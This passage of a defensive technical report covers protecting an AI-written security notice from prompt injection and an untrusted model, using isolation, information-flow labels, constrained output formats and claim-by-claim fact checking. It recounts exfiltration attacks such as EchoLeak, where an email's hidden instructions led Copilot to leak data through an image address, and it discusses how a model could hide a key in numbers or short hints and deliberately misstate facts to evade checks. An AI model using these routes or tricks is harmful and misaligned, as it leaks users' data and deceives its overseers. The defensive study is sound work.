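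Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model can undo the protection. The summary could also persuade its reader to copy private data into a malicious website. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar limit of designs that fix the agent's steps in advance. Hostile text in a calendar can change the content of an email about the day's schedule, though not who receives it. The firm's main concern is the content of the notice.

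Two later systems combine this separation with labels. In CaMeL (Google DeepMind, 2025), the privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before the system fetches the data. Each value in that program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy about which values it accepts (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*).

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, lets the model plan one step at a time. It replaces a result with a name only if the result's label is more restrictive than the conversation's label so far, so the model can still read the trusted parts of an email, such as the date. A policy can also set different rules for different parts of an action. For example, it can require the choice of recipient to be trusted but let the body of the message come from untrusted text. Under that policy, Carla gets her summary.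 FIDES also ranks types of output by how much information they can carry, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 malicious ones in four simulated settings. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o let 152 attacks succeed. FIDES let 21 succeed with its policy checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that the policies permitted or that the researchers thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. Adding labels and policy checks to the ordinary agent also blocked every attack, but the agent then completed far fewer tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

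| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and the gap grew to 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. The models tested are old now, and newer ones would probably handle the hidden values better. But a better model can't recover all the tasks lost to the checks, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy exists to prevent. Girrens and Wang found a similar trade-off in their system, SPA. Its label checks reduced the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo to zero, but also cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%.

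The firm can largely avoid this drawback. Every notice requires the same steps, whatever the report says: fetch the report, have the model rewrite it, and send the result to the customer on file. An ordinary program can carry out these steps, so the firm doesn't need a privileged model.

### Leaks through decisions

FIDES guarantees less than noninterference because it does not rule out implicit flows, in which a secret affects a decision. In an explicit flow, the secret itself goes into the data that leaves. For an example of an implicit flow, suppose an agent reads a secret report, then opens a public web page only if the report mentions a stolen password. Opening the page copies nothing from the report, but anyone who can see the page's visitors learns one bit about the report.

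FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which rules out only explicit flows. This means that for any given sequence of steps the agent follows, changing the secret data doesn't change the public results. The secret may still determine which steps the agent follows, which noninterference would also forbid. Costa and colleagues argue that enforcing noninterference would essentially require stopping an agent from writing anywhere public once it had used a tool that might read a secret, which they considered too restrictive. Their guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the length of network messages.

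The firm can be stricter because its program doesn't make decisions based on the report. It can send every notice at a fixed time after the report arrives, so that neither the sending nor the delay reveals anything. The model still makes choices within the notice, but the label covers those too. The label depends on what the model read, so it applies equally to a quoted key and to a hint hidden in the choice of synonyms.

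*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies implicit flows that CaMeL's labels miss. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it. If the condition causes the program to leave the variable unchanged, the variable keeps its public label, but its value leaks one bit by revealing the condition's outcome. CaMeL can also leak information when it retries a failed run, because the retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked the run may depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak a bit, and enough attempts can leak the whole secret.

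The firm's own program could have the same weakness. If it requests a new notice whenever a check fails, any error message it passes on becomes an input to the next attempt. The number of attempts may also affect when the notice arrives.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close such gaps. Every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. If a secret would determine whether the program adds to a public conversation, the run stops. The researchers proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during the run. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check each step, and covers the software that actually calls the model.

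Because models are partly random, the theorem compares the probabilities of different outputs. Changing a secret may affect whether a run finishes, but it can't otherwise affect what the public sees. If runs fail to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with another, the probability of each public result may differ between the two secrets, but these differences add up to at most 6 percentage points.

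Programs in LLMbda can also relabel untrusted data as trusted, but only with an explicit command, which an auditor can look for. The command can't weaken the protection of secrets. FIDES also allows exceptions, for leaks through decisions and for small outputs such as yes-or-no answers. Garby and colleagues argue that FIDES's exceptions are harder to audit, because nothing in a run distinguishes an intended exception from a leak.

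They tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using three models. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the tasks when not under attack. CaMeL completed 67% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. The gap between 75% and 67% is well within the margin of error, since each figure comes from 48 runs. The relabelling command accounts for part of the LLMbda agent's success. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, the agent's score fell from 75% to 62.5% without the command.

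### Finding out which source mattered

A label covers everything a model might have used, so it can't show what the model did use. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a tool called NeuroTaint that tries to work this out from an agent's log after the run. It looks for three ways in which untrusted material can affect an action:

- **Content.** The agent may copy or paraphrase the material. NeuroTaint looks for shared wording and similar meaning. It can also add a unique marker to the source and search for it later.
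- **Decisions.** The material may change which action the agent takes without appearing in it. NeuroTaint asks a model whether the agent would have done the same thing if the material had been replaced with something neutral.
- **Memory.** The agent may store the material and use it days later. NeuroTaint stores the label with it, so that the connection survives between sessions.

The researchers wrote 400 test scenarios and designed half of them so that untrusted material would affect an action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES missed 92 and raised 106. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for FIDES.

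The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which is designed to block forbidden actions rather than explain them afterwards. The researchers also designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. On two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions, the systems scored almost the same. Still, the results show that a record of what an agent read and did is of little use for working out how its reading and its actions were connected.

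NeuroTaint could help the firm investigate an odd notice, but it can't certify that a notice is clean. Most of the cases it missed involved repeated paraphrasing or delayed reuse. Cai and colleagues also exclude steganography and attackers who can alter the model's weights, and the firm has to consider both.

### Labelling the model itself

All these systems were designed mainly for a trustworthy model that reads hostile data. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted, and Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures, in which the model pursues the wrong aims without outside interference. Input-only use starts from the opposite assumption, that the model rewriting a report may be unreliable even when the report is entirely reliable.

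The lattice can represent this if the model gets a label of its own. Writing ⊔ for the join:

label(notice) = label(report) ⊔ label(instructions) ⊔ label(model)

If the model is trusted and public, the usual systems can omit its label because the label changes nothing. If the model is untrusted, every notice it writes is untrusted, even when an analyst wrote the whole report and nobody injected anything into it. The model's label may also need a secrecy part, because a model can reveal confidential material from its training data.

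Cleaning the report can't make the notice trusted. Methods that relax labels by ignoring the parts of the prompt that didn't affect a reply can't either, because the model's weights affect every reply. The dual-model pattern helps only if the untrusted model is the quarantined one, because an untrusted model in the privileged role can misuse the tools without any prompt injection.

LLMbda partly protects against an untrusted model. Garby and colleagues note that even a fully compromised model has to comply with the policies on its tools, as long as the plan relabels nothing. But the model could comply with those policies without doing what the user wants. In LLMbda, a model's reply takes the label of the conversation that produced it, so a reply to a trusted prompt counts as trusted. A compromised model could therefore propose a payment that nobody asked for, and a check based only on labels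 would allow it. To prevent this, the developer would have to label the model's replies as untrusted from the start.

But a rule about untrusted text would then either block every notice or allow every notice. To approve some and reject others, the firm has to examine the notices themselves, using something other than the model that wrote them. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what influenced a statement and what supports it. The weights influence every sentence of a notice, but the report may still support all of them. Because a label records only possible influence, the firm has to compare the notice with the report to find out whether the report supports it.

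Secrecy labels are more useful to the firm, because they can determine what the model receives. If analysts write their reports in separate fields, each field can carry a list of permitted readers, and the program can give the model only the fields that the customer may read. This withholds the access key, the names of other customers and the analyst's private suspicions. The model then can't quote them, though it may be able to infer some of them from the other fields. The protection also depends on correct labels. If an analyst pastes the key into a field that the customer may read, the program will pass it on, so the firm should also search the text for anything that looks like a key.

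The notice should keep its untrusted label after the firm sends or stores it. Willison warns against feeding one model's output into another, since the output may carry an injected instruction. An untrusted model could also write such an instruction itself. Stored data can cause harm later. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday and pays it on Tuesday when the user asks. Their system stores each result with its label and checks the label again when a later task uses the result. In tests with several linked requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

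### Limiting what the weights know

Isolation and labels don't change the model's weights. A more ambitious idea, called input boxing, is to give an AI system so little information that it can't do anything dangerous, however intelligent it is.

The argument counts the information that the system holds at time T:

I(T) = C + information gathered − information used

C is the information in the system at the start, including what it learned in training. Suppose a harmful goal, such as escaping from the computer the system runs on, requires I(X) bits of information about the outside world. If I(T) stays below I(X), the system can't achieve the goal. This reasoning draws on Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd's theorem in control theory. A controller is anything that steers a system towards a desired state, as a thermostat does. The theorem says that each bit of information a controller gathers about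 a system lets it reduce the system's entropy, a measure of disorder, by at most one bit more than it could without that information.

A short password can unlock a very long message, so a few bits of information can be worth far more than their number suggests. This seems to refute the argument for input boxing, but its defenders reply that the password is valuable only because it gives access to more information. If the system can't use the password to get that information, the password is worth no more than any other few bits.

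The reply works for a model that stops running once it has written a notice, but less well for the notice itself, because its readers can follow up on what it says. If the notice reveals the password to an intruder, the intruder can unlock the message while the model remains confined.

Another problem with input boxing is that C is likely to be far larger than anything the firm adds, even if much of the space in the model's weights holds nothing useful. A 300-word report drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words contains at most about 4,000 bits, while a model with 10 billion 16-bit weights has room for 160 billion. The last term in the formula helps little, because a model can use a fact without forgetting it. Nobody knows how to calculate I(X) for a goal such as deceiving a customer, but it may be small.

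A related proposal would limit what a system can work out, as well as what it can observe. For example, the aim might be to keep the system from learning about its human operator, whom it might otherwise learn to manipulate. Before the system runs a calculation, an overseer estimates how much the result would help someone predict the operator's behaviour, and allows the calculation only if it would help very little. In principle, the system could then do any amount of reasoning about chemistry without learning about people.

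The proposal runs into several difficulties:

- Each refusal is informative, since it tells the system that the calculation would have revealed something about the operator.
- An overseer that can already predict the operator perfectly learns nothing from any result, so it allows everything.
- A result that looks harmless today may become revealing once the overseer has more time to think about it, and by then the system has it.
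- An approved calculation might itself contain an intelligent program that searches for the overseer's mistakes.
- A system may be able to manipulate people without understanding them in much detail.

The most basic difficulty is that a system needs to know about people to do useful work for them. A system that searches for a plan its operator will accept learns about the operator in the process. To write a notice that the firm's customers will understand, for example, the model has to predict what they already know and which words will confuse them, and the same ability would help it mislead them.

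Developers have had more success with removing particular subjects from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models performed much worse on this subject than models trained on unfiltered data, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. This deficit also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject.

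However, the filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. This limits how much filtering can help with input-only use, because the user supplies the material. The firm could choose a model trained without any descriptions of cyberattacks, but each of its reports would contain one. Filtering also removes knowledge but not aims, so a model without knowledge of hacking can still end a notice with a fraudulent link if somebody has trained it to.

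## Narrowing the form of the output

The firm can limit what the model writes even though it can't inspect everything in the model's weights. A model that fills in a form by choosing from fixed lists can't add a fraudulent link, whatever it learned in training. It also has far fewer possible outputs, so each notice can carry less information.

### How constrained decoding works

Before each token of its output, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one accordingly. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the pick:

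1. The developer writes a schema, a description of the permitted outputs. It might require a field called "severity" with the value "low", "moderate", "high" or "critical".
2. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could come next in an output that fits the schema.
3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and picks from the rest.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this filter makes a forbidden output impossible, whereas a prompt or further training can only make it less likely. The filter suits an untrusted model because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

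The guarantee has gaps in practice. OpenAI's guide to its version, *Structured Outputs*, warns that the model may refuse the task or reach its length limit before completing the form. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* notes that the schema can't limit the size of a number or the length of a text field. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 real schemas and found gaps in what they could enforce. The firm should therefore check every form again with its own program and never pass on the wording of a refusal.

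The filter can also change which valid answer the model gives, because it doesn't account for how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. In an example from *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), outputs that begin with a certain token make up about 6% of the valid outputs the model would write without the filter, but 40% of those it writes with the filter on. Any estimate of the model's honest error rate should therefore come from tests with the filter on.

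An output can fit the schema and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving them passages and questions and asking for answers in a set format. Nearly all the outputs had the right format, but on written text the best model got 83.0% of the values exactly right. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as an error where the answer was "American", and the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could. But in some errors the model added information, such as calling somebody an "American country music artist" when the source didn't mention a nationality.

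Zhang and colleagues reduce one kind of error by building the list of options while the model writes. When the model names a database column, for example, it can choose only from columns that exist. This raised the share of queries that returned the right result from 76% to 100%. The firm could similarly limit the "affected device" field to devices that the customer owns. It should take the names from its own inventory, because a list built from the report could include text written by an intruder. The model could still pick the wrong device from the list.

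### From yes-or-no answers to short hints

FIDES, the labelling system built by Costa and colleagues, uses constrained decoding to let an agent get information from untrusted text without reading it. A quarantined model reads the text and answers in a format the agent specifies. FIDES labels the answer with its type as well as its secrecy and trust. Types are ranked by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers, through choices from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can then let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted web page but not on a paragraph from the same page, because the yes-or-no answer gives the page only one bit of influence over the action.

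The order doesn't reflect how many answers an agent has received. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so an agent that has asked 20 yes-or-no questions may have received 20 bits while its label is still the one for a single bit. A developer who wants to limit the total has to count the answers separately.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests agents around a similar idea. The privileged agent, which has the tools, may receive only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer has vetted. The quarantined model can combine these into records and short lists but can't send free text. The researchers argue that a number can't contain an instruction, so an attacker who takes over the quarantined model can't give the privileged agent orders.

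They compared three agents with and without this protection. In the shopping test, a malicious review was written to steer the agent away from the product it should have bought. In the calendar test, the other person asked by email for the user's private appointments. In the bug-fixing test, the bug report included a request for an extra file.

| Agent | What the privileged agent receives | Tasks completed, without and with protection | Successful attacks, without and with protection |
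|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | A list of the time slots the other person suggested | 90%, 91% | 63%, 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | The kind of bug, the size of the repair, and file and line numbers, plus a repair plan | 68.3%, 45% | 98.9%, 0% |

The first two agents did no worse, because a score or a time slot can hold nearly everything they needed from the text. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in the bug reports, which often matter for the repair but don't fit into a list of categories and line numbers.

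An output can fit the required format and still be false. The quarantined model can give a good product a score of zero or point to the wrong file, and Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their guarantee. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Jeong and Xing, 2026) shows that false data disguised as trusted data can make agents take harmful actions without any injected instruction.

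Restricting the output to permitted types also doesn't by itself limit how much information it can carry. A 39-digit whole number can encode the entire 128-bit access key, so a model could use one to pass the key to an accomplice, even though it couldn't use one to give another model an order. The schema may not be able to limit the size of a number, so the firm's own program has to do so.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the lost usefulness by allowing a little free text. Its Explore Agent reads everything but can't act, and its Safe Agent acts but can't read untrusted text. The Explore Agent follows the Safe Agent's work and sends it hints about the next step, each limited to 100 or 200 characters. A hint only needs to supply what the Safe Agent is missing at that moment, not summarise the whole bug report. A detector blocks hints that look like injected instructions.

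On 232 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2, the pair completed 62.5%, compared with 61.2% for an unprotected agent and none for a Safe Agent that received no hints. Standard attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the unprotected agent and never against the pair. The researchers then designed an attack on Twin Agent that made the Explore Agent copy out a prepared hint. Malicious hints passed the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those 57 (4.7% of all tasks) the Safe Agent carried out the attack. When they ran those 11 tasks five more times each, the attack never succeeded, so its earlier successes seem to have been partly luck.

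Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Their design relies on strong models being hard to mislead with a short text. This may be reasonable for prompt injection, but it doesn't help against hidden messages, because an accomplice who reads the hint won't resist it as the Safe Agent does. With 95 printable characters, a 100-character hint can carry about 657 bits, enough to hold the access key five times.

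### Counting the bits in one notice

A free-text notice with 40 places where either of two wordings would do can carry 40 bits, even if a perfect check rejects every incorrect notice. If the model instead fills in a form with five fields and four options per field, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible forms, so each notice can carry at most 10 bits, the limit the firm promised. This limit holds even if nobody checks whether the answers are true, because a simple program can confirm that each answer is one of the four options.

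Checking the answers against the report lowers the figure further. The table shows how many of the four options might be defensible for a typical report.

| Field | Options | Defensible answers | Bits left after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected system | Email, files, website, payroll | 1 | 0 |
| Start of the break-in | Night, morning, afternoon, evening | 1 | 0 |
| Personal data exposed | None, customers', employees', both | 1 | 0 |
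| Severity | Low, moderate, high, critical | 2 | 1 |
| First step for the customer | Change passwords, install an update, restore a backup, call the firm | 2 | 1 |

The remaining two bits come from judgement, and the firm can remove them by writing rules. It might define severity by the kind of data exposed, and use a table that gives the first step for each combination of affected system and severity. Every field then has one right answer that somebody can check. If the check rejects every other answer, the model has no free choices left, and the report and the rules alone determine what the customer reads in the form.

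If a rejection leaves the customer with no notice, or a late one, that is a 1,025th possible outcome, and the model can cause it deliberately by giving a wrong answer. The firm can avoid this by having an analyst correct the form in time for the program to send the notice at the usual hour.

However, some incidents won't fit the form. An "other" option with a text box would accommodate them but bring back all the capacity that the form removed. An "other" option with only a fixed instruction for the customer to call the firm adds one more choice and no free text.

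### Normalisation

Some of the model's free choices make no difference to the reader, such as which date format to use, whether to put one space or two after a full stop, and what order to list events in. Normalisation uses fixed rules to convert all the possible versions into one. If four date formats are acceptable, each date can carry two bits of information, and a program that rewrites every date in the same format reduces this to zero. The order of ten events can carry nearly 22 bits, and sorting the events by time reduces this to zero too.

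For a form, the safest method is to read the values from the model's text, discard that text and write a new file from the values alone. The firm's program then sets the order of the fields, the spacing and the number formats. The check should examine the new file, since the customer will receive it.

Free text needs more rules:

- one spelling for each word, such as "organisation" and never "organization"
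- one unit and one number format for each kind of quantity
- only characters from an approved list, which excludes invisible characters and foreign letters that look like English ones
- no links, remote images or hidden formatting

A glossary can go further by replacing "clients" with "customers" everywhere. If it settles 25 of the notice's 40 choices, 15 bits remain. But a glossary can introduce errors, because "client" can also mean a program that connects to a server. No simple rule can settle which facts come first in a paragraph, or whether a sentence begins with the cause or the effect. Normalisation works best where the firm can list the variations in advance.

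### Links and images that send data out

Links and images need special treatment because they can send information to someone other than the reader. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let an attacker hide private data as invisible characters in a link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

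A later flaw, found by the research group Aim Labs, didn't even require a click (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their emails and files. The researchers sent an email from outside the organisation with instructions that read as if they were for the employee. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image whose web address contained sensitive information from the employee's other material. The browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the researchers' server.

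Microsoft had defences against this. One filter looked for malicious emails, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the browser could load images only from approved sites. The researchers got past all three. The link filter missed some ways of writing a link, and one of the approved sites would fetch outside addresses on request. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers in May 2025 and that there was no evidence anyone had used it in a real attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the problem's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5.

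A check on what the reader may know would have passed Copilot's answer, because the employee was allowed to see everything in it. But the image added a second receiver, the owner of its web address. A remote image in one of the firm's notices could do the same when the customer opens the message, and a web address can hold far more than 10 bits. Even if the address contains no secret, its owner can learn when the customer opened the notice.

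EchoLeak also suggests that removing known kinds of links protects less well than allowing only plain text. Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in one of its assistants by not displaying links at all. If a notice needs a link, the firm's program can insert one from a fixed list after the model finishes.

Cleaning the output only helps if the model has no other way to reach the network. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature: hidden instructions in an email could make the agent itself send data from the user's inbox to an attacker's web address. The data would have left OpenAI's servers while the agent was still working, so no filter on the final answer could have stopped the leak.

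### When a few bits are enough to do harm

Costa and colleagues argue, correctly, that outputs of only a few bits are less useful for delivering malicious instructions or extracting data. But the harm also depends on what the receiver does with the output, so even a few bits can be harmful.

Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent uses the median of the review scores, so a single malicious review among many has little effect. But if the model that scores the reviews is itself untrusted, it can give every review a zero. Its influence on the purchase may amount to only one bit, but that bit determines whether the agent buys.

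Limiting the output's capacity protects long secrets much better than short ones. An intruder who sees a form that holds only 10 bits has almost no chance of guessing a 128-bit access key. But whether a company paid a ransom is a one-bit secret, and the form can hold ten secrets of that size. Such a secret is safe only if the model never sees it or has no free choices in its output.

A few bits can also select a long text. In the bug-fixing agent, a planner that has never seen the bug report writes three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report then picks one and returns only its number. That number carries less than two bits, but it determines which plan the privileged agent receives. This is safe from prompt injection because the attacker didn't help write the plans. If the attacker had written one of them, the number for that plan would deliver the attacker's entire text to the privileged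 agent. A link can also deliver an attacker's text, and the page's owner can change the page after the firm has checked it. Everything that an option can refer to therefore has to come from a trusted source and stay fixed.

The firm should also consider what each field leads the customer to do. The start time of the break-in and the recommended first step both have four options, so each can carry two bits. A wrong start time may cause some confusion, but a wrong recommendation could lead the customer to restore a backup unnecessarily and lose a day's work. It makes sense for a person to approve the recommendation every time, even if a program checks the start time.

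## Checking each statement against the source

A form with fixed options can't describe an unusual incident, so the firm may still want some free text. It then has to check that the report supports what the model wrote, which it can do by going through the notice one claim at a time. The round-trip test won't work here, because nobody can reconstruct a 300-word report from a 100-word notice.

### One notice, claim by claim

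Suppose an analyst's report contains these sentences:

> On 3 March an intruder logged in to the mail server with a stolen password. We do not yet know how the intruder got the password. The intruder opened 212 customer records. The server was offline from 14:20 to 16:05. The intruder also created a second account, which is still active.

The model turns them into this notice:

> An intruder stole a password with a phishing email and logged in to your mail server. The intruder opened 122 customer records. The server was offline for one hour and 45 minutes.

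The model has added a cause and changed a number. The firm can find both errors in five steps:

1. Split the notice into claims that each state one fact.
2. Find the passage in the report that bears on each claim.
3. Test whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is.
4. Compare names, numbers and dates exactly, using an ordinary program.
5. Send any claim that fails back to the model or to a person.

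| Claim in the notice | Passage in the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder logged in to the mail server | "an intruder logged in to the mail server" | Supported |
| The intruder used a stolen password | "with a stolen password" | Supported |
| The intruder got the password with a phishing email | "We do not yet know how the intruder got the password" | Not supported |
| The intruder opened 122 customer records | "The intruder opened 212 customer records" | Wrong number |
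| The server was offline for one hour and 45 minutes | "offline from 14:20 to 16:05" | Supported, but fails an exact match |

The last claim is correct, but a program that searches the report for "one hour and 45 minutes" won't find it. The firm can either extend the program to subtract times or instruct the model to copy the start and end times instead. The second option is easier to check but slightly less convenient for the customer.

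Splitting the notice needs care too, because readers can't check a claim such as "It was offline" without knowing what "it" refers to. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks for *Verifying the Verifiers* and discarded about 42% because the statement was ambiguous or unverifiable on its own. A model that splits the notice may also drop or alter a detail. The untrusted model shouldn't do the splitting, since it could leave out claims to keep them from being checked.

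Sending failures back to an untrusted model is also risky. Each error message gives the model information about what the checker catches, and the model then gets another try. Sending failures to a person instead avoids this, but it is practical only if there aren't many.

### What each method misses

Several methods can do the comparison in steps 2 to 4, and each has a different weakness.

| Method | What it tests | What it can miss |
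|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | Whether the quoted words appear in the report | Missing context that changes the meaning |
| Entailment model | Whether a passage makes the claim true | Plausible additions, and evidence spread over several passages |
| Model judge | Whether a general-purpose model considers the text accurate | Small errors in a long text |
| Schema check | Whether declared names, numbers and sources are on permitted lists | Anything undeclared, and a permitted number attached to the wrong fact |

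Exact quotation is the easiest check to automate, but also to fool. If an analyst writes "We found no evidence that the intruder reached the backups" in a report, a text search will find a match for "the intruder reached the backups", even though the analyst didn't claim that.

An entailment model is trained to judge whether one text follows from another. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) used a small one to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each summarised 200 trials for doctors, for patients and for insurers. The prompts prohibited information from outside the trial record. One person then scored 51 summaries by hand on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55.

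The entailment scores correlated modestly with the hand scores overall (0.304), but had almost no correlation with the hand scores for unsupported claims (−0.058). Williams argues that an invented claim can get a normal entailment score if it is plausible and doesn't contradict the source. In principle this shouldn't happen, because a source can be consistent with a claim without entailing it. The small model may have been poor at the task, and 51 summaries are too few to rule out a weak correlation. But a similar checker bought by a firm could easily miss the invented phishing email.

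Model judges seem to do better when they check separate claims than when they grade a whole text. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) took 100 correct answers to questions and produced five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts altered. It then correlated each checker's scores with the amount of damage, so that −1 would be a perfect result. Methods that split the answer into claims reached −0.82 to −0.87, while models that judged the whole answer reached −0.62 to −0.74. The judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so stronger models may narrow the gap.

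### VERITYGATE and the limits of declared facts

A schema check avoids asking a model for its opinion. In *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026), an ordinary program chooses the best credit cards for a customer, and a language model explains the choice. The model must write its explanation as a list of claims and declare the evidence, names and numbers that each claim uses. A second program applies four tests, or gates:

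1. Every piece of evidence that the claim cites exists.
2. Every declared name is on the permitted list.
3. Every declared number exactly matches one in the evidence.
4. The evidence is of the right type, so that a claim about an annual fee, for example, cites a calculation about fees.

The customer sees only the claims that pass. Gupta tested the system on 150 cases with each of three models. When the models had the full evidence, 80.3% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed. These failures usually came from the fourth gate, where the model had cited the wrong type of evidence, and most weren't false statements. The third gate also rejected "2400.0" when the evidence had "2400.00".

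Telling the models about their errors and letting them retry once helped only a little. The share of claims that passed rose from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Sonnet. Sonnet's explanations also got shorter, averaging about half a verified claim fewer, so part of its higher pass rate came from making fewer claims.

For an untrusted model, the main weakness is that the model declares what the gates should check. In one case, the program passed an unsupported phrase because the model had declared no names or numbers for it, and three human raters found the error. A dishonest model could do this on purpose, so the firm should use its own program to extract the names and numbers from the finished notice. It also shouldn't simply delete claims that fail, because a model could then remove a fact by deliberately misstating it.

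Gupta also had GPT-4o compare pairs of explanations, one consisting of verified claims and the other written without the full evidence. GPT-4o judged each of 150 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. It chose the explanation shown first 83% of the time and changed its verdict in 66% of the pairs. When its verdict stayed the same, it mostly preferred the explanation written without the full evidence. This suggests that the firm shouldn't choose between two notices by asking a model which is better, at least not without trying both orders. It doesn't show that models can't check facts, because GPT-4o was rating usefulness and never saw the evidence.

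### How accurate the best checkers are

The main public test of these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, whose test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. People labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a given document. Checkers are scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch, so guessing would score 50%.

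The best scores are about 80%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.5% for a system their company sells, which asks up to three models about each claim and combines their answers. The best single model on the public leaderboard in November 2026, nimble-v4-max, has almost the same score. Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. The full system does little better than its strongest model alone. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the system scored 80.0% and the model 79.6%, a difference well within the margin of error.

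The averages combine very different results for different kinds of text. GauntletScore caught 92.7% of the unsupported claims in a dataset of Wikipedia citations but only 33 of 57 (57.9%) in summaries of long news articles. One of its component models, reading each summary as a whole, caught 21 of those 57. Several of the extra catches came from checking one sentence at a time, which exposed a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary, similar to one changed number in a notice.

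These figures also depend on human labels that are often wrong. Seo and colleagues used models to flag suspicious labels among 1,749 examples, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. They found that 6.7% of the 1,749 examples had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth place among nine. In their sample from the news dataset just mentioned, the number of claims labelled "unsupported" fell from 47 to 21.

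Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, using two other sets of news summaries. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the label. They sided with the models 71% of the time on one set and 87% on the other, though they had read the models' reasons, which may have swayed them.

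So a checker that scores 80% may be somewhat better or worse than it looks, and a lead of a point or two means little. The firm would learn more by testing the checker on its own notices. It could take some that analysts have verified, plant known errors in half of them, and count how many errors the checker catches and how many correct notices it flags.

### Why most flags may be false alarms

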